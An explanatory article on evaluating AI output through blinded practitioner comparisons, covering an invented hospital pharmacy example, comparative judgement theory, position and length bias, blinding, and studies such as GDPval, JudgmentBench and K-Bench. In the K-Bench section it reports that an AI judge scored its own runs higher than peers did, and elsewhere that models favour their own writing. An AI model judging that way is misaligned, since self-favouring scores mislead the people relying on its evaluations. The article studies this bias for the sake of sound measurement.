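# Blinded Scoring of AI Outputs by Domain Practitioners: Design, Disagreement and the Validity of "Helped, Neutral, Harmed" Verdicts

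## What a blinded practitioner comparison is

A blinded practitioner comparison is a way to evaluate a change to an AI system, such as a new model, a new product or a few added lines of instruction. Practitioners such as pharmacists, lawyers, clinicians or editors read two AI outputs written for the same request and say which is better, or that there is no material difference. They do not know which system or setting produced each output. Once they have finished, the organisers look up where each output came from and translate the choices into a verdict that the change helped, was neutral or harmed.

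The method exists because much professional work, such as a discharge letter or an edited chapter, has no answer key. In law, history and philosophy, two opposing answers can both be of high quality, as Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*. They had sixteen US professors of contract law write answers to typical student questions and then make 2,918 blind choices between a colleague's answer and one from a Google model, each time picking the answer they would rather give to a student. The professors chose the AI answer about 75% of the time. They could also flag an answer as likely to mislead a student or hinder learning, and did so for 3.53% of the AI answers and 12.06% of their colleagues'. The study relied on a shared sense of what good work looks like instead of an answer key. Salinas and colleagues checked for that shared sense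 and found that professors who saw the same pair agreed more often than a common liking for AI answers would produce by itself.

Another way to score open-ended work is with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, object that whoever writes a rubric has to decide in advance what makes an answer good. In their study, 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers from four AI systems to questions in their own specialty, with ties allowed. Most of the questions (620) were ones that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool, and the physicians rated OpenEvidence's answers highest on all five qualities they judged. OpenEvidence also supplied those questions and sent out the surveys, so the ranking deserves some caution. Three AI models also judged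 the same pairs, at a much lower cost. They generally picked the same winner as the physicians but ordered the other systems differently.

Open-ended questions also reduce the risk that a high score reflects recall, since a model may have seen the fixed answers to a public test during training. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of 413 questions that experienced professionals wrote from cases they had worked on, uses expert judges partly for this reason. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, applies blinded expert comparison to 44 occupations.

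### An illustrative example

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses a language model to draft answers to drug-information questions from the wards. Someone proposes giving the model a standing instruction to state how uncertain it is and to refer the asker to a specialist when sensible. The pharmacy wants to know whether the instruction improves the answers. The example and all its figures are invented.

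The pharmacists collect 100 questions and fix their wording. Each fixed question, with any case details, is a *probe*. The comparison has two *arms*. The baseline arm is the model without the instruction, and the instructed arm is the model with it. The model answers every probe once in each arm, and each answer is one *generation*. The separate term is useful because a language model usually draws its text partly at random, so it will often answer the same probe differently a second time. Each probe goes into a new session so that earlier questions cannot influence later answers. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared physicians with a 2023 version of ChatGPT on real drug-therapy queries, also used a new session for each query and kept the original wording.

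A *blind pair* is two answers to the same probe, one from each arm. A random draw decides which answer is labeled A, and a file called the *key* records the result. The key stays closed until scoring ends. A *practitioner* is someone who does, or recently did, the work that the output is meant to serve. Practitioners who score outputs are *raters*. In the illustrative study, the raters are two hospital pharmacists, and each scores all 100 pairs alone.

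In one probe, a junior doctor asks what to do about the warfarin dose of an 81-year-old who is about to start fluconazole, an antifungal that strengthens warfarin's effect on blood clotting. Answer A explains the interaction, warns that the strength of the reaction varies a good deal between patients, advises a clotting test within a few days and suggests a call to the anticoagulation clinic. Answer B also explains the interaction, but its only advice is to cut the dose by a third. The first pharmacist picks A. The second marks "no material difference" because they think any ward would order the clotting test anyway.

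The organisers then open the key, which shows that answer A came from the instructed arm. The first pharmacist's choice of A becomes a *verdict* of helped, and the second pharmacist's response becomes a verdict of neutral. If A had come from the baseline arm, the first pharmacist's choice, made for the same reasons, would have become a verdict of harmed. A verdict is always relative to the baseline. "Harmed" means that the rater preferred the answer written without the instruction, which is a weaker claim than the law professors' flag for an answer that could mislead a student.

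Across the illustrative study, the two pharmacists give 200 verdicts: 98 helped (49%), 72 neutral (36%) and 30 harmed (15%).

Some published studies share parts of this design. Isleyen and Aydemir (2026), in *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, had two oral surgeons independently and blindly score 108 answers that three models gave to drug questions. The surgeons rated each answer on five-point scales rather than choosing between pairs. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), on how AI companions should use what they remember about a user, does use pairs. It compares each model with and without a change, hides the labels, and has raters choose A, B or "cannot distinguish", but its raters were two AI models. On the same 400 pairs, one rater preferred the changed version in 36.5%, preferred the baseline in 21.3% and could not distinguish the rest. The other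 preferred the changed version in 50.8% and the baseline in 28.0%, with about half as many ties. Both sets of ratings showed a net gain, but they gave rather different estimates of how often the change mattered.

### What the averages leave open

A pharmacy director who reads "49% helped, 15% harmed" will probably want to adopt the instruction, but that decision could still be wrong for several reasons.

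The scoring may not have been truly blind, because the instruction makes the model visibly hedge and refer people elsewhere. A pharmacist who knows or guesses what the study is about may be able to tell which answers were written under the instruction. Their scores may then reflect their opinion of the instruction as much as the quality of the answers.

The averages cannot show whether another pharmacist would agree. Suppose two pharmacists each rated the same 100 pairs and gave 49 helped, 36 neutral and 15 harmed verdicts. They may have agreed on every pair. They may also have agreed on none, because one pharmacist's helped verdicts could all fall on pairs that the other called neutral or harmed. Only a pair-by-pair comparison shows how often they agreed.

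Each arm answered each probe only once, so a fresh answer might get a different verdict. The baseline model may usually recommend a clotting test for the patient on warfarin and have happened to leave it out this time. The first pharmacist's verdict would then be a sound judgement of the two texts but would not reliably show the effect of the instruction.

The verdicts in the illustrative study record what two professionals thought of some text. Nobody followed a patient, so the verdicts can't show whether one would have been better off. A referral that looks prudent to a pharmacist at a desk could take up several hours of a ward's time at the weekend, or it could prevent a bleed.

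### Comparative judgement and blinding

The method joins two older practices. The habit of asking for a choice between two things, in place of a mark for each, comes from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone of the University of Chicago set out its theory; Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, starts from the fact that people are inconsistent. The same observer, shown the same two specimens of handwriting on two occasions, may prefer one and then the other. Thurstone treated the perceived quality of a specimen as something that fluctuates around a most common value, and used the fluctuation to measure distance. If an observer prefers specimen 1 to specimen 2 almost every time, the two lie far apart in perceived quality; if the preference is close to even, they lie close together. In symbols:

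S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale of perceived quality. The σ terms are the spreads of their fluctuations, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations within one judgement (a generous mood makes both specimens seem better). x₁₂ is the proportion of choices for specimen 1, converted to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In Thurstone's simplest case, the spreads are equal and r is zero, so the distance between the specimens is about 1.41 times x₁₂, in units of the common spread. If an observer picks specimen 1 in 84% of comparisons, x₁₂ is about 1 and the specimens are about 1.41 units apart.

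In its basic form, Thurstone's law applies to one observer who judges each pair many times and is not allowed to answer "equal". The pharmacists in the illustrative example see each pair once and may call it a draw, so their percentages are not distances on Thurstone's scale. Thurstone extended the law to groups in which each judge sees each pair once, and he thought this safe for practical purposes as long as the group is not split by prejudices for or against particular features of the specimens. A group in which some pharmacists prize caution and others prize brevity would be split in this way.

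Bramley and Oates (2010), in *Rank ordering and paired comparisons*, credit Alastair Pollitt, then director of research at the Cambridge examinations body, with bringing comparative judgement to English examination research in the 1990s. He used it first for recordings of speaking tests and then to compare work from different exam boards or different years. Its main attraction was that differences in examiners' severity cancel out. A strict examiner may give two essays a B and a lenient one may give both an A, but they can still agree on which essay is better. Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, presented the method as a return to the holistic judgement that he assumes came before marking, which is little more than two centuries old. Schools now use comparative judgement on a large scale. No More Marking, an organisation that runs such assessments, has more than 37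 million human decisions in its database. Judges chose the script on the left in 51% of them, so the side of the screen has almost no influence on their decisions.

Comparing outputs in pairs cancels out less of the difference in raters' severity when they may answer "no material difference". Each rater must then decide how large a difference counts as material, and a rater with a higher threshold will return more neutral verdicts on the same pairs. This may be why one of the two AI judges in *Before Bringing It Up* recorded twice as many ties as the other.

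Blinding comes from experiments on treatments. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, defines it as withholding who received which intervention from people whom that knowledge could influence. It credits Benjamin Franklin with the first use of blinding. Franklin blindfolded people so that they could not know when he was applying mesmerism, an eighteenth-century healing technique, and so showed it to be a sham. In AI scoring, the concern is that this knowledge could influence the people who assess results. Trial researchers share this concern. According to *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, assessors who know which treatment each participant received often favour the experimental one.

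The British trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, which the Medical Research Council published in 1948, is an early model of blind scoring by specialists. Crofton (2004), who ran one hospital's part of the trial, describes it in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*. Three specialists graded monthly chest X-rays without knowing which patients had received the drug, and settled their differences, usually slight, by discussion. The trial also counted deaths, which did not depend on the graders' opinion. In the first six months, 4 of 55 patients on streptomycin died, against 15 of 52 on bed rest alone, and the X-rays showed a similar advantage for the drug. Over the next six months both differences narrowed, and patients on the drug deteriorated as their bacilli became resistant to it. The graders' early readings were therefore right about the patients' condition at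 the time but would have been a poor forecast of lasting benefit. The illustrative pharmacy study also has blind graders, but it has no independent measure comparable to the death count.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistently a verdict would be repeated with another rater, another generated output or on another occasion. *Validity* is how well the verdict measures what people take it to measure, which for the pharmacists is real benefit or harm. Bramley and Oates make the same distinction for exams, where a more reliable method gives results that other judges or other questions would reproduce, and a more valid one supports more accurate conclusions about what candidates know and can do. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone calls his scale's unit of measurement "frankly subjective", but the scale can still be tested for reliability through formal checks of internal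 consistency. Consistency does not guarantee validity. Two pharmacists who learned the same outdated rule will agree about every answer that relies on it, and a third with the same training will make the agreement look stronger.

In 2004, fingerprint examiners agreed on a match that was wrong. After the Madrid train bombings, the FBI searched its database for a print found on a bag of detonators, and its examiners matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. According to the FBI's *Statement on Brandon Mayfield Case*, an experienced outside expert analysed the print independently and confirmed the match. The Los Angeles Times (2006), reporting on a review by the Justice Department's inspector general, said that the experts had overlooked "important differences" between the two prints and that the FBI had ignored information from the Spanish police that pointed to another suspect.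 Evidence from outside the circle of examiners exposed the error, which more agreement of the same kind would not have done. The examiners also knew whom they had identified. Mayfield was a Muslim convert who had represented a convicted terrorist. In a passage of the review quoted in ABC News's *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*, one examiner admitted that if the person had seemed less suspicious, the laboratory might have re-examined the match more sceptically and caught the mistake.

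## How a blind pair is built and scored

It takes about ten steps to get from a ward's question to a verdict, and each step guards against a particular error. The order of the steps matters because a rater who learns which answer came from which arm can't unlearn it.

### From the question to two answers

The pharmacists first draw 100 questions at random from the log of questions that wards sent. If the person who proposed the instruction picked them, the set might lean towards doubtful cases, where a statement of uncertainty is most likely to help. Questions written for a test also tend to be tidier than real ones, which can make a model look better than it is. In one *GDPval* experiment, OpenAI cut its task descriptions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. A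 random draw may miss rare and dangerous questions, so the pharmacy could draw extra questions about high-risk drugs and count them separately.

Both arms need the same model version, tools, length limit and temperature (which controls how random the choice of words is). If the instructed arm also ran on a newer version of the model, nobody could tell whether the pharmacists preferred the effect of the instructions or that of the newer version. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, publishes rules for such settings in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It sets the temperature at 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for models that reason first, unless the developer recommends something else. In GDPval, OpenAI instead ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' own interfaces and gave its own models a separate set of tools. That probably brought each model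 closer to its best work, but the results compare whole products and not just models.

The model then answers every probe in both arms, and the organisers keep every answer. Rerunning a probe because of a poor answer in one arm would give that arm an extra attempt. The number of answers to draw for each probe is a separate decision that depends on how much the model's answers vary.

Before scoring begins, the organisers put both answers into the same template, with the same font and heading style, and remove file names and any mention of the model. This stops raters from rewarding appearance when they are meant to judge the advice. Appearance can have a large effect. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. OpenAI removed them with a prompt that made the model check its files for such faults, and *GDPval* reports that prompting increased how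 often experts preferred the model's work by 5 percentage points.

Equalising the answers must not change their wording. OpenAI scrubbed file names but left style unchanged, so experts may still have recognised some models from it. The pharmacy is testing hedges and referrals, so editing them out would remove the difference the pharmacists are meant to compare. If the instruction makes answers longer, the pharmacy can't remove that difference either, but it can record word counts and check afterwards whether the pharmacists simply chose the longer answer.

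### Hiding the source and collecting the scores

The random draw for left and right neutralises position bias, a tendency to favour one side regardless of what is there. Suppose a rater would choose the instructed answer with probability p if position had no influence, and that sitting on the left adds b to an answer's chance. If the instructed answer sits on the left in a share s of the pairs, the study will measure

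p + (2s − 1)b

The bias b enters the result in full when the instructed answer is always on the left (s = 1) and cancels when it is on the left in half the pairs (s = 1/2). Tossing a coin for each pair only approximates an even split. If b is 5 percentage points and 60 of the 100 instructed answers land on the left, the error is 1 point. The organisers can remove this error by putting exactly 50 on the left and choosing which 50 at random. The rater still gets some close calls wrong because of position, but these errors no longer favour either arm.

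Someone who does no scoring should hold the key, which records the draw. Giving a dated copy to someone outside the project takes little effort and also prevents anyone from quietly changing the key later.

Each pharmacist then scores alone. If they discussed the pairs first, the more confident one could sway the other, and the director could learn nothing from their agreement. Each should also see the pairs in a different random order, or both will be tired when they score the same last few probes. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each attorney the tasks in a random order. OpenAI did not randomise the order of items in GDPval.

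Organisers can test whether the scores are reliable by adding two kinds of pair, repeats and check items. For the repeats, ten of the hundred pairs might return in a later session with left and right swapped, and the results would exclude their second scores. A rater who picks the left answer both times has contradicted themselves, and several such cases point to position bias. A check item is a pair for which the organisers already know the right response. In one, an otherwise good answer contains a tenfold dosing error, and a rater who prefers that answer has probably not read it. In another, the two answers are identical, so any material difference a rater reports is an error. OpenAI instead monitored how long its experts took, and reviewers flagged work that looked careless.

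With each choice, the rater writes a line or two of reasons. Because these are written before the result is known, they can't be fitted to it, and they may reveal that a rater is choosing on something irrelevant. But they are weaker evidence than the choices. OpenAI used a model to help sort its experts' written reasons into types of failure. The October 2025 version of *GDPval* lists Claude, Grok and Gemini as losing mostly because they failed to follow instructions. The corresponding sentence in the ICLR 2026 version names only Grok and Gemini, and Claude appears among the models that followed instructions better.

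### Fixing the analysis and opening the key

One job remains before the key comes out. The organisers have to write down how they will count. The illustrative study has 98 helped, 72 neutral and 30 harmed verdicts, and an analyst who has seen them can choose among several honest-looking headlines:

- the instruction helped in 49% of verdicts, if neutral verdicts count as failures to help
- it did at least as well as the baseline in 85%, if they count as successes
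- it scored 67%, if each neutral verdict counts as half a success
- it won 77% of the time, if the analyst leaves neutral verdicts out

All four are correct, and published work uses more than one. OpenAI's main GDPval figure adds wins and ties, while Artificial Analysis counts a tie as half a win for each side. The plan should also settle what happens to a rater who fails the check items, because dropping a rater after seeing their verdicts is an easy way to change a result unnoticed.

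Then the organisers open the key and decode the verdicts. The most likely mistake here is clerical: if someone reads the key backwards, every "helped" becomes "harmed", and the results table will still look normal. Two people decoding separately will catch many slips, and so will the check items. If the answer with the tenfold error wins with every rater, the decoding is probably wrong.

### Choosing, scoring and marking

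A practitioner can judge the same outputs in at least three ways. They can choose between two outputs, score one on its own, or mark one against a rubric.

Choosing the better of two outputs is quick, and it cancels much of the difference between strict and lenient raters. Its main weakness is that it is purely relative. If both answers about warfarin are dangerous, a pharmacist can still prefer the one produced with the instruction, and the verdict will be "helped". Scoring each output separately avoids this, because the pharmacist can give both answers one out of five. But separate scores bring back the differences in strictness between raters, and a rater's own standard can drift over a long session.

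A rubric for the warfarin question might give a point for naming the interaction and another for advising a clotting test, and take points off for an invented reference. The rubric shows where an answer went wrong, and another person can check each mark. The drawback, which Feng and colleagues raised, is that the rubric's author must decide in advance what matters. Raters may also let their general impression of an answer influence their marks on each item, which researchers call a halo effect.

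Pairwise comparison and rubric scoring can be combined. Harvey, a legal AI company, ran preference studies in which experts said that invented content was a main reason for choosing between two otherwise thorough answers. These pairwise choices showed that the earlier scoring had given too little weight to such content. The version of Harvey's legal test run by Artificial Analysis now gives no credit to work that contains a material invention, however many rubric points it earns.

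### What JudgmentBench found

Yang and colleagues compared rubric marking with pairwise choice on 30 legal tasks from a private set compiled by Harvey, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief or revising an indemnity clause. To test which method detects quality, they needed outputs of known quality, so they instructed one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and willingness to take a position. They generated 50 versions for each task at each level.

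The raters were 51 practising attorneys with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, an attorney received one output at each of three levels and either scored all three against an expert-written rubric or chose between them in each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. Attorneys alternated methods from task to task, so none used both on the same task. They could skip tasks outside their field. The study produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices, and took about 242 hours of attorneys' time.

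| Measure | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling all attorneys | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

On the first measure, where 50% is chance, the gap is about 13 percentage points. On the second, where 1 is a perfect match with the intended order and 0 is no relation, the gap is very large. Pooling explains most of this contrast. Each pair of levels in each task received 17 choices on average. If every choice were right 67% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time. A high pooled figure can therefore come from fairly weak individual judgements, and the pharmacy, with two raters, should expect a result nearer to the first row. Pooling helped the rubric much less.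 About three-quarters of the comparisons on single rubric items were ties, and adding raters can't make up for a rubric that omits the qualities that separate two outputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a better rubric might have improved the result.

Length is a bigger problem, because the higher-level output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. An attorney who always chose the longer text would have scored almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the attorneys for 300 further judgements. They kept each excellent output and replaced the weaker one with a new version that was longer than the excellent output. The attorneys had preferred the excellent output in 70.3% of these pairs before the change, but preferred it in only 43.7% afterwards.

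The study splits this result with a simple model. If Q is the advantage from everything except length and L is the advantage from being longer, then

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703
after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Half the difference gives L, about 13 percentage points, and the remaining 7 points of the original advantage are Q. Roughly two-thirds of the attorneys' preference for better work was therefore associated with length. This estimate is imprecise, since the 95% interval for the share of the advantage not associated with length runs from about 6% to 57%. It also doesn't prove that the attorneys were biased toward length, because a longer legal memo may cover more, and a weak output stretched to a target length may have gained useful content.

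Yang and colleagues ran the length reversal only on the pairwise choices, so they could not say how the rubric would have performed under it. The finding still weakens the case for pairwise choice, because some of its speed and apparent accuracy may come from judging by length. The pharmacy's 49% "helped" rate could also partly reflect a preference for longer answers, since an instruction that adds caveats and referrals also adds words.

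*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. On tests with right answers, it found that rankings of models from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy. This is reassuring about averages over many pairs, but it doesn't show that any single verdict is right. The agreement also can't be checked in the fields where practitioners are most needed, because those fields have no answer key.

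### GDPval, a large example

GDPval is the best-known large study built on blind pairs. OpenAI published it in September 2025 to measure how well models do paid work. Experienced professionals in 44 mostly digital occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, and OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

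The graders worked in the occupation the task came from. They saw the request, the files and unlabelled deliverables from models and a human professional, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes each comparison as a win, tie or loss for the model against the human. The baseline is therefore a person's work, whereas in the pharmacy it is the same model without the instruction.

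OpenAI drew three outputs from each model for every task and had three experts grade each output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about as many hours as a full-time employee works in a year. The strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of cases.

OpenAI also had other experts review GPT-5's losing work. They most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic" (roughly 3% were catastrophic), and in 23% of cases the new expert preferred the model's work. A loss in a blind pair can therefore reflect anything from a missing detail to a dangerous mistake, or a judgment that another expert would reverse.

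Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, according to the paper, but this is not the share of identical grades. OpenAI coded a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined the agreement between grades H₁ and H₂ as the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

A tie set against a win counts as half an agreement. Suppose two experts grade ten pairs. They give the same grade on five, one calls a tie while the other picks a winner on four, and they pick opposite winners on one. Their agreement score is 70%, although only half of their grades are identical. By the same formula, the two pharmacists count as half agreeing on the warfarin question, where one chose helped and the other neutral.

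Because expert grading is expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader on GPT-5. It receives the request, the files, two deliverables and a rubric, and picks the better deliverable. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. It agreed with them less often on output from OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own writing. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably, for example because they needed internet access. OpenAI offered the grader as a cheap substitute but still recommended human experts.

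### Who grades GDPval tasks in 2026

GDPval-AA, the public ranking that Artificial Analysis runs on the 220 tasks, now uses AI judges instead of practitioners. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the first version used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro. In June 2026 the company moved to a panel of three AI judges and, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, set the scale so that the human experts' deliverables scored about 1,000 points.

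The current version, 2.1, keeps much of the blind-pair protocol. Two models' submissions appear unnamed, in random order, as A and B, and one judge drawn from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 decides which is better. The company converts the results into Elo ratings, a scale from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. It anchors the scale by fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points.

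In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866 points, 266 more than the anchor. Under the usual Elo formula, that lead gives it an expected score of about 82% against the anchor, counting ties as half-wins. The second model had 1,857 points, so the two would be almost evenly matched, and the margins of error are around 25 points.

The original study's 47.6% reflects how professionals judged a model's work against another professional's, whereas an Elo rating of 1,866 reflects how three AI models judged a model's work against other models'. The earlier 66% agreement doesn't apply to these ratings, because it was measured with a different grader on older, weaker outputs. In JudgmentBench, GPT-5.4's ordering of the three quality levels had an average correlation of only 0.375 with the attorneys' ordering when both compared outputs in pairs.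 AI judges can rank dozens of models every month, which no panel of experts could do, but the ranking needs to be checked against a fresh sample of expert grades before anyone reads it as professional opinion.

### Forced choice or "no difference"

JudgmentBench required its attorneys to pick a winner every time, while GDPval allowed ties. A forced choice yields some information even when a rater's preference is faint, and it avoids the problem that raters disagree about how large a difference must be to count as material. It also prevents tired raters from marking every pair as a tie.

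A forced choice has the drawback that raters must pick an answer even when they have no preference. At best they guess, and at worst they favor an answer for its position or length. A forced choice also hides the difference between an instruction that improves half the answers and spoils the other half and one that changes nothing, because both win about 50% of the pairs. A pharmacy director would want to know which had happened, and the neutral option makes the difference visible.

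In the illustrative study, a forced choice would have turned the 72 neutral verdicts into 72 picks. If those picks had split evenly, the instruction's share would have been 134 of 200, or 67%, the same as counting each neutral verdict as half a success. If the pharmacists had picked the longer answer in most of those pairs, the share could have risen towards 85% even though their opinions of the advice had not changed.

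The pharmacy could ask raters both which answer is better and whether the difference would matter on the ward. The first question gives a choice for every pair, and the second marks the choices that the rater thinks are material. Asking both adds a few seconds per pair, and the organisers must decide before they open the key which question will determine the verdict.

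## What raters are blinded to, and whether the blinding holds

A study that calls its raters blind has usually hidden only one or two facts from them. The five facts that matter most are the model's name, whether a person or an AI wrote the text, which arm is the intervention, what the study is testing, and how other raters scored the same pair. Knowing any one of these can bias a rater's scores, even if the other four are hidden.

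### What there is to hide

Raters who see a model's name may let its reputation influence their scores. Someone who has read that a model leads the rankings will probably read a vague sentence in its answer more generously, and someone who distrusts the company may read it less generously. Hiding names from raters removes this bias, whereas hiding them from developers is meant to prevent tuning to the test. Hiding names from raters makes no difference in the illustrative pharmacy study, because the same model wrote both answers.

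Hiding whether a person or an AI wrote each output matters when one arm is human work, as in GDPval or the study of law professors, because it removes prejudice for or against machine-written text. The pharmacists know that a model wrote everything they read. This may make them stricter or more lenient, but it should affect both arms about equally.

The pharmacy does need to hide which answer came from the instructed arm. A pharmacist who argued for the instruction at a staff meeting may give its answers the benefit of the doubt, and one who thinks it a waste of time may look for faults in them. The random order and closed key are meant to prevent both.

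Those precautions achieve little if the raters know the study's hypothesis, because they can then identify the instructed answer by its hedges. A pharmacist who doesn't know the hypothesis may notice that one answer in each pair hedges more, but can't tell whether the hedging is the new feature or existing behaviour that the hospital wants to remove. Hiding the hypothesis also removes the temptation to give the organisers the result they seem to want. It is hard to hide in a small department where everyone attended the same meeting. The pharmacy could borrow raters from another hospital, or mix in pairs that differ in some other way so that hedging stands out less.

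Each pharmacist scores alone because raters who see others' scores tend to move towards them. Pharmacists can still see each other's scores if they share a spreadsheet or the display shows a running tally.

### What a label does to a score

Experiments with false labels provide the clearest evidence that labels change judgements. In August 2026 *Judgment and Decision Making* published a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. According to its preprint, *Bot or not*, each participant in the first experiment read one story, written either by a person or by ChatGPT. The researchers told half the participants that a person had written the story and the other half that ChatGPT had. Some of these labels were false. Participants then rated the story's quality and how absorbing they found it.

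The label on each story did not depend on its real author, so the researchers could measure the effects of the text and the label separately. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that participants rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher than the human ones for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Participants also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written. ChatGPT stories falsely labelled as human received the highest ratings.

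Accounts of the sample size differ. The preprint reports 1,498 people for this experiment and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports 1,682, while The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports nearly 2,000 for the whole study. Il Foglio reports that each participant read six stories, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that each read one of six, which fits the preprint. The study therefore compared ratings from different people, whereas a rater given a labelled pair would see both labels side by side and might react to them more strongly.

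A label can spoil a comparison. Suppose readers would rate the ChatGPT story d points higher without labels, and a human label is worth h points more than an AI label.

true labels: ChatGPT's lead = d − h
swapped labels: ChatGPT's lead = d + h
no labels: ChatGPT's lead = d

With true labels, the study would understate ChatGPT's lead, and if h were larger than d, the human story would win. Averaging the results with true and swapped labels recovers d, as long as the label has the same effect on both kinds of story.

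An earlier experiment found a similar label effect. In 2024, the communication researcher Chu and his co-author Liu gave people two versions of the same stories, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and varied the labels. An AI label lowered the ratings whoever had written the story, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, though Chu still considered AI worse than people at writing engaging stories. More recently, the University of Michigan Alumni Association's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that University of Michigan researchers found people judged AI-assisted creative writing less authentic and less enjoyable even when the content was identical.

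These experiments concern creative writing, where many readers care who the author is. A pharmacist checking a warfarin dose may care less, or may judge a machine more harshly because a patient could be hurt. The nearest evidence from professionals is that assessors in psychological trials tend to favour the experimental treatment when they know who received it. This makes a label effect among pharmacists plausible but does not show how large it would be.

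### How the source leaks out

Removing the label from an answer doesn't blind raters if other details show where it came from. Models often repeat certain phrases and layouts, such as a bold heading over every paragraph. One arm may usually produce longer answers, or refuse more often and always in the same words. The scoring software may also show a file name, a response time or a price. Organisers can remove file names and prices without changing the answers. Style, length and refusals are harder to deal with because they are part of what the raters are judging.

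*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) removed identifying clues unusually thoroughly. It took 178 requests that users had sent to K-Dense Web, a commercial research assistant for scientists, and had nine models carry out each one, making 1,602 runs. Three AI models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.5) scored every run from 0 to 10. No human scored the runs, so the study tests blinding on AI judges and provides little direct evidence about practitioners.

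Before the judging, Brueckner and colleagues replaced directory names with coded identifiers and redacted model and company names wherever the models had written them. They also withheld the price per token (a short piece of text, the unit in which vendors charge), because it can identify the vendor. They acknowledge that none of these steps removes writing style.

The judges also received a log of each model's actions, which may have been another clue to its identity. Claude Opus 5 checked its own work about 24 times per run, while Gemma 4 31B did so less than once. Nemotron 3 Ultra finished about three-quarters of its runs without producing a file. A judge that had learned these habits could have used them to identify a model. But without the log and the files, the judges could not have assessed how the work was done.

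K-Bench drew 200 requests and dropped the 22 that at least one model refused, so that every model would face the same tasks. This also removed a possible clue to the models' identities, but the benchmark can't be used to assess how they handle requests near the limits of what their makers allow. Excluding refusals would be a greater loss for the pharmacy. If the instruction sometimes made the model decline to advise on a dose, the pharmacists would have to see those answers, even if they recognised the arm at once.

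Two of the three judges were also contestants, so Brueckner and colleagues could check whether the judges still favoured their own runs after the scrubbing. They took the gap between a judge's average score for its own runs and its average for everyone else's, and subtracted the same gap as the other judges saw it:

self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's score for others) − (peers' score for that judge − peers' score for others)

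The subtraction removes the effects of the judge's general strictness and the real quality of its runs, at least as the other judges rated it. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own runs an average of 7.90 and the other models' runs about 5.05, a gap of 2.85. The other two judges also rated GPT-5.6 Sol's runs above the rest, but only by about 2.02. Its self-preference was therefore 0.83 points, roughly twice the gap between first and second place in the final ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first overall, although both other judges put Claude Opus 5 first. Grok 4.5's self-preference was only 0.11.

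The result could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised its own work, or that it rates highly the same qualities its training taught it to produce. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same company, second, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. Brueckner and colleagues could not tell whether recognition or a real difference of opinion about quality caused the gap. A pharmacist who prefers answers that read like their own would produce the same pattern without guessing the source.

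### How well people recognise AI text

Members of the public are often poor at telling AI writing from human writing. In the second and third experiments of *Bot or not*, 905 people read one story of each kind and guessed who had written it, doing no better than chance. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news texts and could not reliably tell the output of six language models from human writing. Participants in *A moral Turing test* (2026) read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and identified the source more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time.

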